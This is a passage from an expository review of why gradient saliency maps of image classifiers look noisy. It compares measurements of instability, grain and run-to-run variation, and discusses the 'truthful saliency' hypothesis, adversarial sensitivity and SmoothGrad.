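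Skip connections slow the decline by adding a layer's input to its output, which gives every path a way around the layer that inactive units can't block. On their own, they change the correlation from $(1/2)^L$ to $(3/4)^L$, which still falls exponentially. The correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, when skip connections are combined with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread, and with a factor $\beta$ that shrinks each layer's contribution. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta = 1$, while a plain network of that depth has practically none.

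Batch normalisation makes shattering worse in a plain network. Units in the deepest layers otherwise tend to be either always on or always off, so those layers behave almost linearly. Batch normalisation turns most units on for about half the inputs, so the gradient jumps at many more points.

Balduzzi and colleagues found the same contrast between plain and skip-connected convolutional networks of up to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. But their analysis applies to untrained networks, and they expected shattering to decrease during training. Jiang and Chen's trained networks fit the theory only loosely. ResNet50 is less steady than the shallower ResNet18 (0.64 against 0.83), as expected from its depth. But VGG16, which has no skip connections, scores about the same as ResNet18 (0.84), and Swin-B and ViT-B/16 are at opposite ends of the range although both have skip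 connections.

### Measuring grain

A map can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Grain shows up as strong fine waves. Jiang and Chen computed the strength of each wave with a Fourier transform, took logarithms so that a few strong waves would not swamp the rest, and averaged over all orientations to get a profile $P(r)$ for each spatial frequency $r$. Their high-frequency share is the part of the profile above half the maximum frequency:

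$$R = \frac{\sum_{r > r_{\max}/2} P(r)}{\sum_r P(r)}$$

Pure static has a flat profile and would score about 0.5. Because of the logarithms, a share of 0.55 doesn't mean that 55 per cent of the gradient's energy is in fine detail.

| Model, from grainiest to smoothest | Training | Cosine after one brightness step | High-frequency share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | standard | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Swin-B | standard | 0.36 | 0.55 |
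| ResNet50 | standard | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| VGG16 | standard | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| ResNet18 | standard | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| CLIP | on images paired with text | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| DenseNet121 | standard | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | standard | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| ViT-B/16 | standard | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| ResNet50 (Salman) | adversarial | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50 (Engstrom) | adversarial | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| ViT-B (Mo) | adversarial | 1.00 | 0.17 |

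The eight standard classifiers average 0.48 and the three adversarially trained ones 0.28. Within a single architecture, adversarial training also lowers the figure, from 0.55 to between 0.31 and 0.35 for ResNet50 and from 0.37 to 0.17 for a ViT-B. But it doesn't always steady the gradient. On a closely related measure of consistency, a ResNet50 that resists unusually large perturbations (up to 8/255) scored only 0.28, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary ResNet50.

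In Jiang and Chen's measurements, attention-based models don't consistently have smoother gradients than convolutional ones. Swin-B uses attention but is as grainy as ResNet50, and the convolutional InceptionV3 is almost as smooth as ViT-B/16. Jiang and Chen do remark that attention-based models have smoother gradients, but they compare only ViT-B/16 with ResNet50 when they say so.

The table also confirms that grain and instability are different properties in real networks. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B have nearly the same share of fine detail, but one brightness step turns ConvNeXt-B's gradient by about 30 degrees and Swin-B's by almost 70. ConvNeXt-B's gradient is the grainiest in the table, yet among the standard classifiers only ViT-B/16's is steadier. Rapid fluctuation at this scale is therefore unlikely to fully explain its grain.

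Jiang and Chen computed the high-frequency share from gradients averaged over a batch of pictures. This is a weakness because averaging tends to cancel features that differ between pictures and keep those the maps have in common, such as a fixed pattern imposed by the architecture. The share in any single map may therefore be different.

*Season* (2026) also found a smoother gradient in ViT-B/16 than in ResNet-50. The ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy in the gradient was 0.88 for ViT-B/16 and 1.75 for ResNet-50. If the two bands cover the whole spectrum, high frequencies account for about 47 per cent of the energy in ViT-B/16 and 64 per cent in ResNet-50, so the transformer's gradient is still far from clean.

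Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, filter out high frequencies and find that the best cut-off differs between architectures, which fits this variation. They describe the fine detail as artefacts that contaminate the gradient. This description is an interpretation, because a spectrum measures how much fine detail a map has, not whether the network uses it. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, summarise the same kind of spectrum by its expected frequency and take it as evidence that the network does rely on fine detail.

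### Thirty networks and one picture

To measure run-to-run variation, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18 from different random starting weights. The training set was Imagenette, which consists of ten ImageNet classes, here at 128 by 128 pixels. The networks were almost equally good, with accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent. For each test picture, Woerl and colleagues computed all 30 logit gradients, then the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the overall size of the two:

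$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

The average over all pictures was 0.59, so the part that varied between networks was about 70 per cent larger than the part they shared. VGG19 also scored 0.59, and the much deeper ResNet101 scored 0.44. On CIFAR-10, the three architectures ranged from 0.44 to 0.56.

If each map is the shared part plus independent variation, these ratios imply that the cosine between two networks' maps is about $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2)$, which is 0.26 for ResNet18 and 0.16 for ResNet101. Replacing a network with an equally accurate one therefore seems to change the gradient more than altering the picture by one brightness step does, even for Swin-B, though the two measurements come from different datasets and architectures.

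Random starting weights explain only part of the variation. When Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same starting weights and varied only the randomness during training, such as which pictures went into each batch, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83. (The 0.69 differs from the 0.59 above because it comes from a separate set of networks.) A slower training method gave 0.79, so the variation wasn't caused by the fast schedule alone. ReLU's kinks don't explain it either, since their VGG19 on Imagenette used a smooth activation function and varied about as much as ResNet18.

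They also trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, to see which features of the architecture affected the ratio. Wider layers raised it and extra layers lowered it. The largest drop came from adding ReLU or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Linear networks with a single layer varied least.

Woerl and colleagues show photographs, including one of a golf ball, for which two networks' maps hardly overlap. They chose these examples by hand to show large variation, so the averages are better evidence of how much maps usually differ.

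Two conflicting maps can both be right, because each is the gradient of a different function. Suppose four inputs always have the same value $x$ in real data, and each network learns to use just one of them, with weight 4. All the networks output $4x$ on real data. Their gradients are $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, $(0, 4, 0, 0)$ and so on, and each gradient exactly describes its own network. It also correctly identifies the important input, since removing any other would leave that network's output unchanged. If equal numbers of networks use each input, the mean gradient is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.58, almost the same as for ResNet18.

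The example shows that a ratio of 0.59 is compatible with perfectly faithful maps, but not that real networks differ for this reason. Woerl and colleagues watched maps from many networks in sequence and thought the variation came partly from networks focusing on different features of the same class, mixed with background noise. They say the variability doesn't imply that the attributions are wrong, though they consider the attributions sometimes incomplete.

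They wanted to use classifiers to learn about the world, for instance which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. For that purpose, whatever depends on the starting weights is noise, so they recommend averaging the maps of many networks. Averaging 30 maps raises the ratio about 5.5-fold. In the four-input example, the average $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ correctly shows that all four inputs are related to the output, but it describes none of the networks. Averaging is therefore unsuitable for explaining why one particular network made a decision.

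Other explanation methods vary too. SHAP, a popular method that scores features by their average contribution across many combinations of features, had lower ratios than the raw gradient on every network and dataset, between 0.25 and 0.42. SmoothGrad, applied on top of Integrated Gradients, had higher ratios than the raw gradient, but they stayed below 1. Smoothing within one network can't remove a real difference between two networks.

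### Transformers, language models and closed models

For image classifiers, the evidence on instability and grain now covers the main families of architecture, including vision transformers. But ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt and CLIP date from 2020 to 2022, so even the 2026 measurements provide little evidence about the newest vision models. There is less evidence on run-to-run variation. Woerl and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left vision transformers to future work, and there seem to be no comparable figures for transformers.

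Language models are harder to fit into this scheme. A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into an embedding, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The raw gradient therefore has thousands of entries per token, and researchers must reduce them to one score before they can rank words. *ABLE* (2026) uses the product of gradient and input,

$$\alpha_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} S$$

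where $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $S$ is the log-probability of an answer. This can hide a large gradient. With an embedding of $(1, 2)$ and a gradient of $(2, -1)$, the score is zero, although small changes to the embedding would affect the answer.

The kinds of noise also change meaning in text. Neighbouring words need not have similar importance, so grain has no obvious counterpart. Slightly changing an embedding can test for instability, but the result usually matches no real word, and readers can see any change to the words themselves. Run-to-run variation carries over more easily, as long as scores are compared per token rather than per embedding dimension, because each separately trained model learns its own embeddings.

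Several recent works describe gradients in language models as noisy without measuring the noise. *GrAInS* (2025) notes that raw gradients can be unstable, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can accumulate as a model generates text token by token. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), researchers have mostly used conventional gradient methods on older models such as BERT. *Noiser* (2025) does apply one such method, gradient-times-input, to newer open-weight Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters, but its scores measure faithfulness, not noise.

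The closest available figures for variation between training runs are for attention scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten variants of DistilBERT, a small language model, by adding random noise to its attention weights. Rankings of words by attention had an average correlation of 0.64 between variants, and 88 per cent of neighbouring pairs of tokens swapped order in more than a tenth of comparisons. With actual fine-tuning, only 14.5 per cent of neighbouring pairs did so, which means the added noise was a poor imitation of retraining. Neither result measures how much the gradients would vary.

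Outsiders can't make these measurements on closed commercial models, because backpropagation needs the network's weights and a company's interface returns only outputs. If an image classifier's interface returned exact scores, someone could approximate the gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time, which would take 150,528 queries for a small photograph. A language model's interface accepts text, so a user can't submit a slightly altered embedding. Unless the company publishes measurements or shares the weights, claims about gradient noise in its models are extrapolations from open models.

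## The view that the noise shows how the network decides

The first and simplest explanation that Smilkov and colleagues suggested for the noise in gradient maps is that the maps are right, and the pixels that look randomly scattered to a person may be central to the network's decision. They gave this possible explanation two sentences before developing a different one. Kim, Seo and colleagues called it the "Truthful Saliency Maps" hypothesis in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), and rejected it.

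The hypothesis is more plausible than it sounds, because training only requires a network to get the labels right. Thousands of weak cues spread over a picture may let it do that as well as the few strong ones a person would use.

A simple model can have scattered weights that fully describe how it decides. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a logistic regression, which is a linear model that outputs a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6 per cent of them wrong. Its logit gradient is the same for every picture, so instability cannot explain any noise in it. A person looking at the signs of the weights would not readily connect them with 3s and 7s. When Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, up or down according to those signs, the error rate rose to 99 per cent.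 A shift of that size is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

Even when a deep network's gradient looks grainy, it correctly measures how sensitive the class logit is to small changes in each pixel. The hypothesis that the scattered pixels are also central to the decision is a claim about importance, which needs separate evidence.

### What smoothing may hide

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the best-known argument for taking the noise seriously. They pointed out that many attacks use raw input gradients to construct adversarial examples. An explanation method that smooths away the gradient in the background may therefore hide that the network is quite sensitive to the background. If someone can change the label by imperceptibly altering the sky, a map that leaves the sky blank is misleading.

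They also suggested that the need for smoothing might point to a fault in the networks. A network that is easy to attack may be hard to interpret because its behaviour really is erratic. If so, a better visualization of its gradient would not help.

The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It changes every input value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, upwards where the derivative is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each input then contributes $\epsilon |g_i|$ to the change in the score, and because all these contributions have the same sign, none of them cancel:

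$$S_c(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)) - S_c(x) \approx \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

Take a picture with 150,528 input values and a step of 1/255, one brightness level. Suppose the absolute derivatives average 0.01, a figure chosen only for illustration. The logit then changes by

$$\frac{1}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.01 \approx 5.9$$

If an attacker lowers one logit by 5.9 and the others stay the same, the odds of that class fall by a factor of about 365, so a probability of 99 per cent drops to about 21 per cent. With random noise of the same size, most of the contributions cancel, and if all the derivatives are the same size, the logit typically changes by only about 0.015. The attack changes the logit nearly 400 times as much because it uses the sign of every derivative, including those of pixels that look like static on the map.

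The same arithmetic gives some support to Ross and Doshi-Velez's worry about backgrounds. Suppose the object fills a fifth of the picture and has an average absolute derivative of 0.02, while the background has an average of 0.0075. The object looks more than twice as bright on the map, but an attacker can move the logit by about 3.5 by changing only the background, compared with about 2.4 by changing only the object. A cleaned-up map that shows the background as black would misrepresent where the network is vulnerable.

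But shuffling the map's pixels would not change the sum of absolute values, and a smooth map with an average absolute derivative of 0.01 would imply the same change of 5.9. So the calculation shows that many faint pixels can matter together, but not that their grainy arrangement matters.

The fast gradient sign method also differentiates the training loss rather than a single class logit, and the gradient of the loss is parallel to the gradient of the log-odds. Changing one logit by 5.9 might not change the label, because the other logits may move in the same direction. Ross and Doshi-Velez's argument therefore supports the raw gradient of the log-odds more directly than it supports the raw gradient of a class logit.

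### How far the slope can be trusted

The estimate of 5.9 assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the step, and in many networks it does not. After a random change of at most one brightness level, ResNet50's loss gradient had a cosine of 0.64 with the original. If an attack turns the gradient by about as much without changing the gradient's length, the component along the original direction is about a third smaller by the end of the step. The attack then gains less than the formula predicts, but still a lot.

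In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested the approximation more directly. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different defences at different strengths, then attacked them with changes of up to 0.5 per cent of the pixel range, or about 1.3 brightness levels. The attack success rate closely tracked the average size of the loss gradient across all the training methods. Penalising large gradients during training also protected the networks against iterative attacks, which recompute the gradient at each step. The researchers concluded that adversarial vulnerability comes mainly from the gradient and less from curvature.

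This is good evidence that the size of the gradient matters for small but finite changes. But it concerns averages over many pictures, and doesn't show that the pattern of any one map reliably shows which pixels matter.

Part of the same work also counts against the idea that this sensitivity reflects what a network has learned. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected the effect of an attack to grow in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this. Before training, programmers usually set a unit's weights to random values of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so that its output doesn't grow with the number of its inputs. The effect of an attack then grows as

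$$\epsilon \times d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

Doubling the width and height of a picture quadruples the number of inputs and doubles the effect. This holds for untrained networks of many architectures, since the proof depends mostly on how the random weights are scaled.

To test whether this effect survives training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a network at each size. Copying pixels adds no information, and accuracy stayed the same. The gradients and the vulnerability still grew with $\sqrt{d}$, unless the training included strong protection against attacks. Gradients were also larger on test pictures than on training pictures. They thought this might mean that networks partly revert to their initial, random behaviour away from the training data. If so,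 some of the scattered sensitivity in a gradient map is real but left over from the random starting weights, and the network never learned to use it.

The rippled line $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ shows both the appeal and a limit of the truthful reading. A step of 0.031 from the bottom of a ripple to the top gains 0.2 from the ripple but only 0.03 from the trend. An explanation that leaves out the ripple misses most of the effect that someone limited to small changes can have. But the ripple is flat at its lowest point, so the slope of $f$ there is 1. Extrapolating from the raw gradient gives a gain of 0.03, when the actual gain is 0.23. A single derivative can therefore hide sensitivity to small changes, which is one reason attackers often take several steps.

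### Retraining the network

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested their suspicion about the networks by training new ones with a penalty on the gradient. Training minimised

$$H(y, \hat{y}) + \lambda \lVert \nabla_x H(y, \hat{y}) \rVert^2$$

where $H$ is the usual cross-entropy loss between the labels $y$ and the predictions $\hat{y}$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea goes back to Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun in the early 1990s. Ross and Doshi-Velez used small convolutional networks on three sets of simple pictures: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and letters (notMNIST).

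The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples that had fooled other networks, but examples made specifically for them often still worked. In a pilot study with 11 people, participants thought that 16.4 per cent of the altered MNIST digits made for a penalised network showed the digit the attacker wanted, compared with 2.0 per cent for an ordinary network. On house numbers, the figures were closer, at 46.3 and 40.0 per cent. The differences in how often participants found the network's mistake at least reasonable had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, just short of statistical significance.

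Ross and Doshi-Velez thought the gradient maps of the penalised networks looked smoother and made more intuitive sense, but said they couldn't make any quantitative claims about this. To produce these maps, they differentiated a measure of how far the predictions are from complete uncertainty, rather than a class logit or the loss. For a confident prediction, the gradient of this measure is nearly the gradient of the predicted logit minus the average gradient of all the logits.

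The penalty acts on the gradient's size, and a small gradient can be as grainy as a large one, so a reduction in size alone does not explain why the maps also became smoother. Differentiating once at a single picture gives a noisy map for one network and a cleaner map for another, so the noise must depend at least partly on the network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports the same kind of contrast between ordinary training, which gave noisy, diffuse maps, and adversarial training, which gave sharper but sometimes brittle ones.

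However, retraining doesn't show what the original network relied on, because the penalised network is a different function. Someone who thinks the noise is an unimportant ripple can accept all these results and say that the penalty flattened it.

### A corner full of random pixels

Kim and colleagues tried to refute the truthful hypothesis with pixels that could not be informative. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 after replacing the 10 by 10 pixel square in the top left corner of every training picture with random values. Accuracy on test pictures hardly changed. The corner held no information about the class, yet the gradient there was not zero, so they concluded that gradient maps can be untruthful.

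The experiment shows that a gradient map can highlight pixels that are irrelevant to the *task*, but those pixels may still affect the *network's* output. Training on random corners tends to reduce a network's response to them, but not necessarily to zero. If a logit ends up as $5a + 0.1n$, where $a$ is a useful feature and $n$ is a random corner pixel, the gradient of 0.1 for $n$ correctly describes a small flaw in the network. To show that the map is wrong about the network, one would have to replace the corner with new random values and find that the output changes much less than the map implies. Kim and colleagues caution that their result doesn't mean all the noise in gradient maps comes from irrelevant features.

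A second experiment comes closer to measuring importance. Kim and colleagues separated the object from the background in 100 correctly classified pictures. They switched off the network's internal activations for one or the other, a few at a time in random order, and recorded the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. Switching off the object's activations reduced this margin more than switching off the background's did.

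This is evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which pixels scattered over the background matter as much to the decision as the object. It doesn't explain the noise on the object itself. Switching off activations also gives the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so the effect sizes are hard to interpret.

Kim and colleagues themselves explain the noise by proposing that ordinary networks don't filter out irrelevant features before the output. In their networks, background features seemed to pass through the ReLU units about as often as object features, although they judged this by looking at examples rather than counting. If they are right, the gradient correctly traces open paths from the background to the logit, and it is a mistake to assume that an open path must carry something important.

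### From sharp changes to grain

Mehrpanah and colleagues give a mathematical argument that grain reflects how the network works. They connect the spatial frequencies in a gradient map with a frequency of the network itself, which is high when the output changes sharply as a pixel's brightness changes. The rippled line has a high frequency in this second sense, although it has only one input and so no real map.

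They summarise the grain of a map by its *expected frequency*:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

Here $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency $\omega$, averaged over all orientations. If half the power is at a frequency of 0.1 and half at 0.3, the expected frequency is 0.2. A grainier map has a higher expected frequency. The gradient values are replaced with their ranks before the expected frequency is computed, so that a few very large values don't dominate.

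The theorem, in its informal version, applies to data such as photographs, where neighbouring inputs tend to have similar values. It states that the more high-frequency content a network has as a function of its inputs, the more its gradient map has across the picture. The argument begins with a known approximation. A very wide network behaves in training much like a weighted sum of comparisons with its training pictures $x_i$:

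$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

The function $k$, called a kernel, measures how similar two pictures are. For ReLU networks it resembles the Laplace kernel, $e^{-|\Delta|}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two pictures' values. This kernel has a sharp peak at $\Delta = 0$.

Along a row of pixels, a photograph may go from slightly brighter than a training picture to slightly darker. If the difference is 0.01 at one pixel and −0.01 at the next, the derivative of the Laplace kernel is about −0.99 at the first pixel and +0.99 at the second. Two neighbouring pixels with almost the same brightness therefore get opposite and nearly maximal gradients, because a sharp peak in the network's response to brightness produces a sharp jump in the gradient map. With a smooth kernel such as $e^{-\Delta^2}$, the derivatives are only about −0.02 and +0.02.

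This is an attractive explanation of why neighbouring pixels get unrelated values, but its proof relies on many simplifications. It replaces the network with a kernel method, an approximation that is accurate only for extremely wide networks under particular training conditions. It considers one training picture and one crossing point, and treats the difference between the pictures as a straight line near that point. It also assumes that the picture is continuous and smooth, which Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge rules out edges. Real photographs are full of edges, and classifiers presumably use them. Mehrpanah and colleagues also assume, without proof, that the features a network learns vary as smoothly across the picture as the photographs do. The theorem is therefore better read as a prediction to test than as a guarantee about trained networks.

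### Rounding off the ReLU

To test it, Mehrpanah and colleagues changed how sharply a network's units respond. They replaced the ReLU with SoftPlus,

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

which rounds off the ReLU's corner and approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta = 0.9$, the slope goes from 0.498 to 0.502 as $z$ rises from −0.01 to 0.01, while the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1.

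They trained convolutional networks without skip connections or batch normalisation on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They stopped training each network once it reached a fixed accuracy, which was 60 per cent on Imagenette, because ReLU networks usually learn faster. On each dataset, expected frequency rose on average across ten random starts as the activation function came closer to a ReLU.

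On Imagenette they also applied other explanation methods to both kinds of network. The results, multiplied by 10,000, include a measure they call the explanation gap, which is meant to show how far a method departs from the network it explains:

| Method | Expected frequency, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Expected frequency, SoftPlus | Gap, SoftPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0.000 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
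| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

Smoothing the activation function nearly halved the expected frequency of the raw gradient. Applying SmoothGrad to the ReLU network reduced it by only a little over half as much. When the network was already smooth, SmoothGrad reduced the frequency very little further.

Mehrpanah and colleagues changed only the activation function, from ReLU to SoftPlus, differentiated in the same way, and got a cleaner map. This is the best evidence here that grain comes from the function the network computes. It is weaker evidence that networks use fine detail to make decisions, because an untrained ReLU network has the same sharp corners in its units. The SoftPlus network also reached the same 60 per cent accuracy with about half the expected frequency, so whatever produced the ReLU network's extra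 grain was not needed to reach that accuracy.

High-frequency information might help networks reach higher accuracies. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the cap and trained for about 200 passes through the data, the smoother networks finished with lower accuracy. They attribute this to the networks' reduced ability to learn high-frequency information, which would support the view that such information helps. But they also note that the standard ways of setting starting weights suit ReLU networks better, so the smoother networks may just have been harder to train.

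Other architectures fit the theory less well. A vision transformer trained on Imagenette had a slightly lower expected frequency with ReLU (0.239) than with the smooth function GELU (0.248), the reverse of the prediction. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that transformers correspond to a different kernel. In convolutional networks, batch normalisation increased the fine detail considerably whether the activation was sharp or smooth, so the ReLU is only one of several causes of the noise.

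Muzellec and colleagues identify another source of noise in max-pooling, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient that average-pooling mostly avoids. If a patch holds the values 0.50 and 0.49, the gradient credits only the larger value. That is correct for changes smaller than 0.01, but raising the smaller value by 0.02 would change the output. The noise here accurately reflects the network's arithmetic, but it would be odd to say that the network based its decision on one pixel and ignored its neighbour.

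### A gap that is zero by definition

The raw gradient has a gap of zero in both networks, and it would be easy to read this as proof that it is the most faithful method. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the gap through surrogate functions. A surrogate function is a function other than the network whose gradient an explanation method in effect reports. SmoothGrad, for instance, gives the gradient of a blurred version of the network, as long as the gradients keep their signs when averaged; *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that averaging absolute values breaks this relation. If $f$ is the network and $\tilde{f}$ is the surrogate, the gap is

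$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde{f}) = \int \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde{f}(x) \rVert^2\, dx$$

The raw gradient involves no surrogate, so $\tilde{f} = f$ and the gap is zero, as Mehrpanah and colleagues say. The gap would be zero for any network, however erratic, whether or not the scattered pixels influenced its decisions. Because the gap measures distance from the raw gradient, using it to argue that the raw gradient is faithful would assume the conclusion.

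The published figures measure even that distance only indirectly. The surrogate is usually not available as a separate function, so the values in the table are differences in expected frequency between a method's map and the raw gradient. Two maps can have the same expected frequency and highlight different things. The measure is unaffected by shifts and rotations, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage, but this means that a gradient map moved fifty pixels to the left, wrapping round at the edge, would still have a gap of zero. Integrated Gradients has a gap of only 0.007 on the ReLU network, although it measures something different from the raw gradient.

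The gap is still useful as a warning. SmoothGrad's value of 0.104 indicates that its map of the ReLU network describes something noticeably smoother than the network itself, and users who want to know about tiny changes should be told that. We can't tell from the gap whether the removed detail had anything to do with the prediction.

An earlier paper from the same group, *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025), gives a reason to doubt that the noise reveals much about how the network decides. It shows that differentiation exaggerates high frequencies. The derivative of $a\sin(\omega x)$ is $a\omega\cos(\omega x)$, so its height is the original wave's height multiplied by its frequency. Two waves of equal height contribute equally to the output, but one with ten times the frequency of the other contributes ten times as much to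 the gradient. The paper gives this as one explanation of why raw gradient maps look scattered and noisy.

This is why the ripple dominates the slope of the rippled line. But at $x = 5$, where $f$ is about 5, the ripple accounts for at most 2 per cent of the output. Although a gradient map of a network with many such ripples would accurately show the effect of tiny changes, its most conspicuous feature would be something that barely affects the score.

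## The view that the noise comes from taking the gradient at a single point

Critics of the raw gradient accept that it is an exact derivative, but they argue that the derivative at one point is the wrong thing to report. For example, the slope of 11 at $x = 0$ is a poor guide to the rippled line as a whole. Critics disagree about where the noise in image classifiers comes from, and each proposed source has led to a different method for removing it.

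### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues proposed that the slopes of a class score fluctuate at small scales without meaning anything. Ordinary training gives a network no reason to have smoothly varying derivatives. If the fluctuations are meaningless, the gradient at one picture is less informative than the average gradient around it. SmoothGrad estimates that average by adding Gaussian noise to $n$ copies of the picture, computing the gradient at each copy, and taking the mean:

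$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when $\sigma$ was 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, though the ideal level varied between pictures. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

With enough copies, the result is the gradient of a blurred network:

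$$S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[S_c(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

Moving $x$ slightly moves every noisy copy by the same amount. The change in the average score is therefore the average of the changes in the individual scores, which gives

$$\nabla S_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

The kinks in a ReLU network cause no trouble, because the score is continuous and a random copy of the input almost never lands exactly on a kink. Averaging the score over Gaussian noise added to the input is the same as convolving it with a Gaussian, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it.

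Blurring a wave $\sin(\omega x)$ in this way multiplies its height by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, so the noise flattens the wave only if $\sigma$ is large compared with $1/\omega$. The rippled line $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ has $\omega = 100$, so noise of $\sigma = 0.05$ multiplies the ripple by $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004. The ripple's contribution to the slope drops from at most 10 to less than 0.0001, and the smoothed slope is almost exactly 1 everywhere. With $\sigma = 0.005$ the factor is 0.88, and the slope still swings between about −8 and 10.

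These figures assume an unlimited number of copies. Averaging 50 independent copies reduces random fluctuation by a factor of about 7. The slope of the rippled line has a standard deviation of about 7 across noisy copies, so an average of 50 would typically miss the correct answer of 1 by about 1. Averaging 50 copies may therefore make a map look clean without making its individual values accurate.

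The original evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 pictures and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than raw gradients or Integrated Gradients, especially for objects on plain backgrounds. They also thought SmoothGrad separated the classes best in pictures with two objects. They said there was no ground truth for a numerical test. Their observations therefore show that the maps are more plausible, but not whether they are more faithful.

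SmoothGrad's recommended noise is also stronger than this view would suggest. Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated the fluctuations with noise of standard deviation 0.01, which is invisible, but they recommend noise at least ten times as strong. For brightness values from 0 to 255, that means a standard deviation of 25 to 51 levels, which covers the picture in obvious static. If the gradient fluctuated only over imperceptible changes to the image, much weaker noise should average the fluctuations away. Either the gradient also fluctuates over larger distances, or SmoothGrad cleans up maps partly for some other reason.

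### What the average describes

A defender of the raw gradient can reply that SmoothGrad explains the surrogate $S_\sigma$, while the network that classified the picture is $S_c$. This reply is correct, but it makes the raw gradient look more special than it is. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including raw gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the network with a simpler function near the input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error of the approximation. For SmoothGrad, integration by parts makes this visible:

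$$\nabla S_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, S_c(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares linear fit to the network's scores at the noisy copies. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, this slope becomes the raw gradient, so using the raw gradient also means choosing a neighbourhood, one of zero width. Someone who uses the slope of 11 to predict the effect of a step of 0.063 is also relying on a surrogate, a straight line that diverges from the real function almost immediately.

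It then matters how well the linear fit describes the neighbourhood. For the rippled line with $\sigma = 0.05$, a slope of 1 accounts for a third of the variance in the output, and the ripple accounts for the rest. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the same slope accounts for 98 per cent. SmoothGrad would give a slope of 1 in both cases, so its map would not show how good the fit was.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more generally that we can learn nothing tangible about a complex function from a single explanation at a single point unless we assume that the function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. It suggests providing more information alongside the explanation. For a gradient, that could mean reporting how far the input image can change before the linear prediction fails. The argument applies most obviously to the raw gradient, but it also applies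 to a SmoothGrad map without an error estimate.

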